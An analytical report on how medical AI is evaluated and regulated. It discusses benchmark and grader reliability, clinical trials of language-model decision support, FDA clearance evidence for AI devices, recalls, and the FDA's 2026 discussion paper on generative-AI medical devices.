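The physicians had unlimited time and internet access, but their score does not mean that more than half of their advice was wrong. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that about a third of the examples came from physicians looking for the models' weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations were over-represented by a factor of 3.5. A rubric can also favour long answers, which have more chances to meet a criterion, and busy doctors tend to write short ones. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, so an independent repeat would be more useful than a more precise score.

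Scores from different rubrics are not interchangeable. GPT-5.2 scored 45.9 here but 88.0 on the ordinary HealthBench in the comparison that heise online describes. The questions differed, and the graders may have too.

### Checking the scorers

Researchers need to know how well doctors agree before trusting a grader. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians judged whether answers met 911 criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.51. On a scale where 1 is full marks, their total scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average. If one model beats another by 0.05 on a few dozen answers, the difference may therefore be due to the choice of doctor.

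Having doctors grade a language model's answers is slow and expensive, so many researchers ask a second model to do it. To validate the second model, they have doctors grade a sample of the same answers and compare the results. Buckley and colleagues collected 9,217 scores that doctors had given in seven studies and used them to test three leading models as graders: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

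| Cases | Agreement between physicians | Best of the three models with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| NEJM Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency patients at a Boston hospital | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark Diagnostic Cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Grey Matters Management Cases | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The table overstates the models' performance because each row shows the best model, chosen after the results were known. When grading answers to the Landmark cases, Claude agreed with physicians only 28% of the time and GPT-5 only 30%. Physicians and Gemini gave the same answers an average mark of 74%, while GPT-5 gave them 59% and Claude 57%. Changing the grader could therefore change a result by 17 points, more than the gap between GPT-5.4 in its clinical workspace and the physicians on HealthBench Professional.

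Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores for between two and 46 cases per task. On three of the five tasks, it agreed with the physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other, and its scores reproduced the main findings of five published studies. Grading this way is cheaper and more consistent, but a model trained on a panel's scores also copies the panel's mistakes and leniency, so reproducing a study's finding does not show that the original panel was right.

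A model grader that agrees with clinicians on one criterion may not agree with them on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five model graders with clinicians in which even the best grader reproduced human ratings for only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends checking each criterion separately, since a model may be good at noticing missing facts but poor at judging whether a treatment is safe.

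Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used a model as a grader, and they list further biases. Graders may favour an answer because it comes first, is longer, presents weak reasoning fluently, or comes from a related model. To reduce these biases, researchers can shuffle the order, hide which model wrote each answer, limit length and repeat the grading. Buckley and colleagues checked whether a model favoured its own answers and found no systematic sign of it.

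### Real questions and real records

Some tests use questions from working doctors, which are less tidy than exam questions. In the third part of the comparison that heise online describes, twelve US physicians, who did not know which model wrote each answer, rated answers to 100 questions that doctors had asked a GPT system at NYU Langone Health. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence. 149 physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each grading questions in their own specialty. Models used as graders differed systematically from the physicians but generally agreed with them about which tool was best.

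Each set of questions came from users of one of the tools being compared or of a related tool. Doctors learn what a tool handles well and may stop asking it other questions, so each set could favour the tool it came from. JMIR, a publisher of digital-health journals, reports that OpenEvidence demanded the retraction of the NYU comparison, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable flaws in its methods. OpenEvidence has a commercial interest in the results, and its complaint does not prove the methods wrong. But the exam and HealthBench parts did rely on a panel of three AI models to assess answers, and such panels need checking against doctors' judgments.

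Testing a model on patient records shows whether it can handle abbreviations, irrelevant details and gaps. One of the studies that PrecepTron re-scored used records of emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 model did about as well as internal-medicine physicians at each stage from arrival to admission, and its diagnoses improved as more information came in. This is stronger evidence than a vignette provides. But a record contains only what the staff thought to ask, examine and write down, so the model benefits from their judgement. A test on past records also doesn't show whether doctors would follow the model's advice.

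### What 4,609 studies tested

In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (*Nature Medicine*, March 2026), Chen, Alyakin and colleagues counted how often researchers use each kind of test. Their review covers 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025, or about three a day.

| Type of test | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
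| Examination-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |
| Prospective randomised trials, included in the row above | 19 | 0.4% |

More than three-quarters of the studies did not use real patient data. Bedi and colleagues had earlier reviewed 519 studies and found that only 5% used such data, according to *Large language models in healthcare quality management*. Progress may explain some of the difference, but the two teams may also have defined patient data differently. Bedi and colleagues also found that 15.8% of studies examined fairness and 1.2% examined calibration.

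Language models outperformed humans in 33% of the 1,046 direct comparisons that Chen and colleagues found. Some of the other 67% may have been ties rather than human wins. The result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and on the humans' level of training, but the 33% figure gives the same weight to beating a medical student on exam questions as to beating a specialist on patient records.

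At least a quarter of the studies had samples smaller than 30, too few for a precise estimate of accuracy. OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of those evaluated and Google's Gemini and Bard 13.1%, so the review contains much less evidence about models from other companies. The most common task was communicating with and educating patients, at 17%.

A language model did much of the reviewing. Researchers usually validate this by having people independently classify a random sample of papers, then reporting how many eligible papers the model missed and how often it miscategorized papers. The review's abstract doesn't give these figures. *Large language models for systematic reviews* (2026) concludes that reviewers need clearer reporting and stronger safeguards before they can routinely rely on these tools. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*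 reports that several earlier studies had models assess their own output.

The main findings of Chen's review would hold even if the model had made fairly large errors. If it had overlooked half of the randomised trials, the true number would be 38, still less than 1% of the studies. The 33% figure is less certain, because deciding who won a comparison takes more judgement than recognising an exam question.

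The review *Clinical trials on AI language model use in digestive healthcare* (KeAi, 2026) found 14 randomised trials of language models in digestive disease, of which four had been published and ten were still running.

### Doctors working with a model

The best-known test of doctors using a chatbot is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with simulated patients. The trial recruited 50 US physicians in late 2023. All of them could use their usual resources, such as medical websites, and half could also use GPT-4. Each had an hour for up to six cases, which were based on real patients and had never been published. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in marked the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

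| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The adjusted difference in scores between physicians with and without GPT-4 was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it (2 to 30). The second interval is wide because the researchers ran the model only three times on a few cases.

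The physicians gained little or nothing from access to GPT-4, even though it diagnosed better than they did. They may have written poor prompts, held on to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test any of these explanations. Inexperience is a plausible explanation, since 29 of the 50 physicians used such models less than once a month or had hardly ever tried them. The comparison also somewhat favoured GPT-4, because the researchers had refined its prompt over several attempts and gave the physicians no such help.

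Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025 that compared clinicians with and without a language model. The reviewers could combine results from only two or three studies for any one outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of adding a model (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | Risk ratio 1.59 (0.08 to 32.74) |
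| Combined score for diagnosis and management | 2 | 4.9 points higher (0.7 to 9.1) |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer (4.2 shorter to 5.0 longer) |

The first interval, which comes from only two studies, gives almost no information. If clinicians alone were right half the time, the ratio could not exceed 2, yet the interval's upper limit is 32.74. The second result is statistically significant, but its prediction interval runs from 32 points worse to 41 points better, so the next study could find anything from a large decline to a large improvement.

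Wang and colleagues also found that models improved the quality of documentation, but with factual error rates of about 26% to 36%. A more complete and better organised note can still contain a false statement, which a grader who rates only overall quality may miss. In studies that also tested a model alone, clinicians using a model did not always do better than the model alone, which is consistent with Goh's result.

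### A trial in Kenyan clinics

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a language model on patients receiving ordinary care. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

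GPT-4o read each record as officers in the AI group filled it in, and automatically showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Clinicians had to request advice from an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025).

The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. Research staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and independent family physicians judged the reported events. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

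The raw counts slightly favour ordinary care, while the adjusted ratio leans towards the tool. Adjustment mattered because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, so differences between clinics could distort the raw comparison. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Neither the raw counts nor the adjusted ratio shows a clear effect, and the change in direction between them is a reason for caution.

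The researchers planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. They found no sign that the tool caused serious harm, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

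The notes improved. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, for both the recorded diagnosis and the treatment plan. Some of the improvement may be the model's own writing, because officers could copy its suggestions into the record. Correct use of antibiotics and antimalarials did not measurably change.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal. They rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow it to be unjustified in 72% of cases. Good advice often failed to change what people did, as with the radiologists who saw a model's warnings of blocked bowels and still missed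 half the cases.

When software helps write clinical notes, a well-written plan for the wrong disease can be much harder to spot from the notes alone than by examining and testing the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, designed a study at two Nigerian clinics to avoid this problem. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after seeing a model's feedback. Physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, then judged both plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

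### Old scores and newer models

GPT-4, the model in Goh's trial, was several generations old by late 2026. Its 92% score and the physicians' 76% are historical, because both the models and doctors' experience with them have changed. Chen's 33% combines comparisons from nearly four years, including many with early versions of ChatGPT, so it is not the chance that a current model would beat a doctor.

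Even when a study is published quickly, newer models may have replaced the one it tested. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients in spring 2025, and by the time *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026, OpenAI had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5. The paper names the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the first patients joined on 22 April, so either the model changed during the trial or the label is inexact. Papers therefore need to report the dates a model was used along with its version number.

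Newer models are better at answering health questions. OpenAI had physicians write answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel compared these with answers from successive models. Across 3,500 responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models. It missed fewer warning signs and asked for missing information more often. OpenAI also reports that the share of ChatGPT's health answers that its automated monitors flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months.

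Progress looks slower on HealthBench Professional, where GPT-5.4 scored 1.9 points more than GPT-5. Using GPT-5.4 in the workspace for clinicians raised its score by another 10.9 points. A hospital therefore needs test results for the whole product, including its instructions and sources, as well as for the model inside it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests, so the scores probably understate how well the best models can now do on the same questions.

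PrecepTron is one way to keep test results current as new models appear. Researchers can give an old set of cases to a new model, grade its answers by the original panel's standards and compare them with the answers doctors gave at the time. This measures only how the model performs alone. To find out whether doctors now make better use of a model, researchers still have to recruit doctors and repeat the study.

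## What regulators' records show about cleared devices

In the United States, a company can usually start selling medical AI without a study of how doctors use it or how their patients fare. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most of this software because it resembles a device already on sale.

### Clearance by similarity

The usual route is the 510(k), named after a section of US law. The company picks an existing device, called the predicate, and argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not make the new device less safe or effective. For a model that reads scans, the supporting evidence is often a test on stored images. The route often requires no clinical trial (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2026).

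Two other routes have stricter requirements than 510(k). De Novo review is for new kinds of device without a predicate, and the company has to show that its product is safe and effective in its own right. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and requires clinical evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2023. Of these, 668 (96.7%) went through the 510(k) route, 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

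A predicate may have reached the market by resembling an earlier device. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, warn that gaps in evidence can pass down such a chain. Suppose the first device finds 90% of fractures, and each later one finds 2 percentage points fewer than its predicate. The fifth successor finds 80%, although each drop was small. A comparison with the predicate alone might not reveal this decline, but FDA reviewers also see each product's own results, so they could stop it.

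*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* covers what companies submitted for about 70 devices. Of these, 8.6% had a formal clinical trial and 68.6% had a retrospective analysis of existing patient data. For the other 22.8%, companies reported no clinical testing beyond what they did to build the model. Skipping clinical tests is easier to defend for a small update than for a new product, and this group included four of the seven devices that went through a "special" 510(k), a quicker review for changes to a company's own product.

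### A count of trials

Abulibdeh and colleagues started with all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They used software to extract trial registration numbers from the FDA's online 510(k) summaries, then looked for papers linked to those registrations. They also ran an automated search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device names alongside words such as "mortality" and "readmission".

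| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial with a patient outcome as its main measure | 3 | 0.2% |

In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health, and in three it was a process measure. Nine trials had fewer than 100 participants, and another 16 had between 100 and 500. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34. Nine trials reported results for any subgroup, and only three of those reported them by race or ethnicity. The paper's table lists four of the 34 as retrospective, so the number of prospective trials may be 30.

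Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials, or 0.3 trials per 100 devices. The rate was 9.5 per 100 for cardiovascular devices and 9.7 per 100 for neurology devices.

### What the count leaves out

More than three cleared devices may have been tested on whether they improve patients' health, although AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reported that only three had. The count relies mainly on trial numbers in FDA summaries, and a summary written at clearance is unlikely to mention a trial that began later. It also draws on a PubMed search, which could find some later trials but would miss papers that don't name the product in the title or abstract. The count excludes trials that measured deaths only as a secondary outcome. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed companies' unpublished studies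 and that they did not search systematically for unregistered ones.

Counts that use a broader definition of testing find much more of it. *Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) describes a count that looked for any study of clinical performance at the time of clearance. MedTech Dive describes a 2024 count by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, who classed a test as prospective if it took place in patient care or used data collected after the study began.

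| Count | Devices | Evidence counted | Devices with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | Linked, registered prospective trial | 34 (2.5%) |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | Prospective data in the FDA summary | 53 (8%) |
| Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues | 292 with validation data | Prospective validation | 148 (51%) |
| The same 292 | 292 | Randomised trial | 22 (8%) |
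| Study described by Hayes | 903 | Any clinical performance study | 505 (56%) |

The second row is the most direct evidence that 34 is too low, since it shows more devices with prospective data in a list half as long. The 51% figure is too high because it leaves out devices with no validation data.

The 1,357 devices also differ in the testing they need. Software that outlines a liver before radiotherapy needs a careful comparison with experts' outlines, but probably not a trial that counts deaths. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort all the devices by risk or by how independently they act, so the paper doesn't show how many should have had an outcome trial. The list probably also counts some updated versions of the same product as separate devices.

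Even if only one device in ten needed an outcome trial and the search missed nine of every ten such trials, there would be 30 trials for about 136 devices, leaving more than three-quarters of those devices without one. The count is therefore good evidence that few cleared devices have been publicly shown to improve health, but poor evidence that companies have tested almost nothing. It also can't show that AI is worse than other medical devices, because the researchers had no comparison group.

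Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that the FDA require evidence in stages: tests on varied stored data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients afterwards. The minimum size for the outcome trial looks too small. With 1,000 patients in each group and an event rate of 10%, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate to about 6.5%, which is twice the relative effect of the electrocardiogram alerts in Taiwan.

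### What the public summaries report

The FDA's summaries are often the only public account of how a company tested its product, and many contain little detail. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* gives the share of the 691 devices whose summaries included each item below.

| Item in the summary | Devices |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 323 (47%) |
| Whether data collection was retrospective or prospective | 305 (44%) |
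| Locations of the test sites | 127 (18%) |
| Any assessment of bias | 60 (9%) |
| Patients' demographic characteristics | 31 (4%) |

Where summaries gave locations, the median was four sites, so some companies do test at several hospitals. But a buyer can seldom find out whether any of those hospitals resembled their own. Six devices had data from a randomised trial.

The median reported sample size was 300 patients. If half of them had the disease, the margin of error for a sensitivity of 90% would be about 5 percentage points. For a group that made up a tenth of the patients, it would be about 15 points. Many of these tests were therefore too small to compare patient groups reliably.

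FDA reviewers see a fuller file than the public does, so a company may have run a test that its public summary leaves out. But according to Medical Device Network, the FDA has said that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing, real-world conditions.

### Recalls

A 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, cited by Abulibdeh and colleagues, found that about 6% of 950 AI devices had been recalled. Nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance, which suggests that some faults were there from the start and that more testing might have caught them.

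These figures alone don't show that clinical testing prevents recalls. That would require comparing recall rates between tested and untested devices. If testing made no difference and 80% of all devices had no prospective test, about 80% of recalled devices would also have had none. A fair comparison would also have to account for sales and time on the market, since people are more likely to discover a fault in a product that many hospitals have used for years.

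A low recall rate is also weak evidence that a device is accurate. When a model misses a tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and then nobody reports a malfunction. Software that crashes or mislabels images is more likely to be recalled than software that is slightly less accurate than its maker claimed.

### Software outside the records, and Europe

FDA records don't cover all clinical models. On 6 January 2026, the agency relaxed its requirements for software that supports clinical decisions (Goodman and Morgan, 2026, *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*). The Bipartisan Policy Center says some companies design products to fall outside the FDA's authority, for example by avoiding explicit medical claims. Stricter clearance requirements would not affect these products and might encourage companies to make more of them.

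In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a clinical evaluation of every device and continued data collection after launch. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, a notified body, usually a private organisation authorised by a member state, checks the evidence. The regulation generally requires a clinical trial only for implants and the highest-risk devices, so European companies can also often rely on existing data. They have to publish a summary of the clinical evidence only for those devices, so a count like Abulibdeh's would be harder in Europe. Dreyer and Hillis (2026), both doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital, argue in *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* that outdated US rules can drive innovation abroad. They think the FDA moves too slowly for the technology, whereas Abulibdeh and colleagues think it clears devices without enough evidence. Both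 criticisms could be right if the FDA asks for a lot of paperwork and little clinical testing.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

No device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way as of September 2026, according to MedTech Dive. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices that sets no rules. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. The agency says it is considering a new approach because a language model may have too many inputs and outputs for testers to check a representative sample, as they do with ordinary software (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

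The paper classifies each function of a device by what the software does, from giving information to acting alone, and by how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four levels of software activity. The examples below are illustrative and do not come from the FDA.

| Activity | Limited consequences | Severe consequences |
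|---|---|---|
| Non-directive | Explains how a skin cream works | Summarises a scan report before cancer surgery |
| Action-directing | Suggests exercises for a stiff shoulder | Tells someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital |
| Action-taking, with a clinician supervising | Books a routine eye test after a nurse agrees | Orders chemotherapy after a doctor agrees |
| Fully autonomous | Sends reminders about a routine check-up | Changes an insulin dose |

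Risk rises towards the bottom right of the grid, and the FDA could ask for more evidence there. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't move it up to the non-directive row. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper also suggests that functions for patients may need tighter controls, because people without medical training are less able to spot a mistake.

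The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to deciding whether a device is good enough, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. The first part, benchmarking, would resemble an exam, with reusable tests of medical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. The second, clinical confirmation, could involve past patients' data, a silent trial, simulated patient encounters, clinicians' judgements of the output or a prospective study. The company would test the finished product and not just the language model inside it, a choice supported by the HealthBench Professional scores.

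The comparison with doctors is imperfect because software can fail on easy cases even when it handles hard ones. A medical exam can be short because examiners know that someone who can interpret a difficult X-ray can nearly always interpret an easy one. The system that took the mock radiology exams, however, got some of the hardest X-rays right and some of the easiest wrong. A benchmark for software therefore needs plenty of easy cases as well as hard ones. A pass is also weaker evidence about untested tasks than it would be for a doctor, so clinical confirmation matters more.

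The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might regularly repeat the benchmarks, watch for declining performance and have clinicians review samples of output. Lenz says the agency has offered a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to follow through, and that it may need new legal powers to impose new monitoring duties. The exchange would protect patients only if the monitoring were carried out. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, has already opposed universal monitoring requirements in response to a separate FDA request.

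Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the discussion paper does not say which functions count as medical devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the FDA's three existing risk classes. The discussion paper does suggest that developers of general-purpose models could voluntarily file information with the FDA, which device makers could then cite in their own applications. Formal rules could be years away. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance documents years later.

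### What the comments ask for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, by RAPS's count, and their advice varied widely. One of the more detailed came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, including device makers and AI developers. It supports using the two axes to guide how much evidence a company should provide, but not as a new system of legal categories. It worries that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the grid instead of the risk, and it wants clear criteria with worked examples. The criteria should cover errors in both directions, since sending healthy people to hospital also does harm.

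The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", because a general label could suggest human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The radiology exam supports this view. The Chamber is less convincing when it asks the FDA not to presume that tools for patients are riskier. It argues that the risk depends on what happens between the output and any action, including whether a qualified person checks the output. This is a sensible way to judge risk, but there is often nobody to check the output when a patient uses a chatbot at home.

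*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that developers are best placed to evaluate their own products. This is true of a model's design and general accuracy, but less so of its performance at a particular hospital. In an interview published by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute, one researcher cites the Epic sepsis model and calls local validation non-negotiable. Making developers liable could still help if it gave them a reason to supply the data and tools hospitals need for local validation.

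Some disagreements predate the discussion paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after an FDA meeting in November 2024, AdvaMed said the agency's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated review routes. More recently, some lawyers have questioned the FDA's authority over software that performs a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. US states license doctors, so a federal competence test for software could make it unclear which regulator is in charge.

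### Models that hospitals build themselves

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, instead of treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes the plan, which three experts interviewed for the article supported. Gottlieb had earlier argued in AEI's *New FDA policies could limit the full value of AI in medicine* that classing advanced tools as medical devices could keep them out of electronic records, where they can combine many kinds of patient data.

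The case for separate rules is strongest when a hospital uses a model only on its own patients, because the hospital can test the model on the people it is meant for. A 510(k) application based on stored data from four other hospitals would add little to that evidence. The case is weaker if the hospital shares the model, so the rules would need to define when a shared model becomes a product. They would also need to make hospitals publish their test results. Otherwise, outsiders would find these models even harder to assess than the ones the FDA clears.
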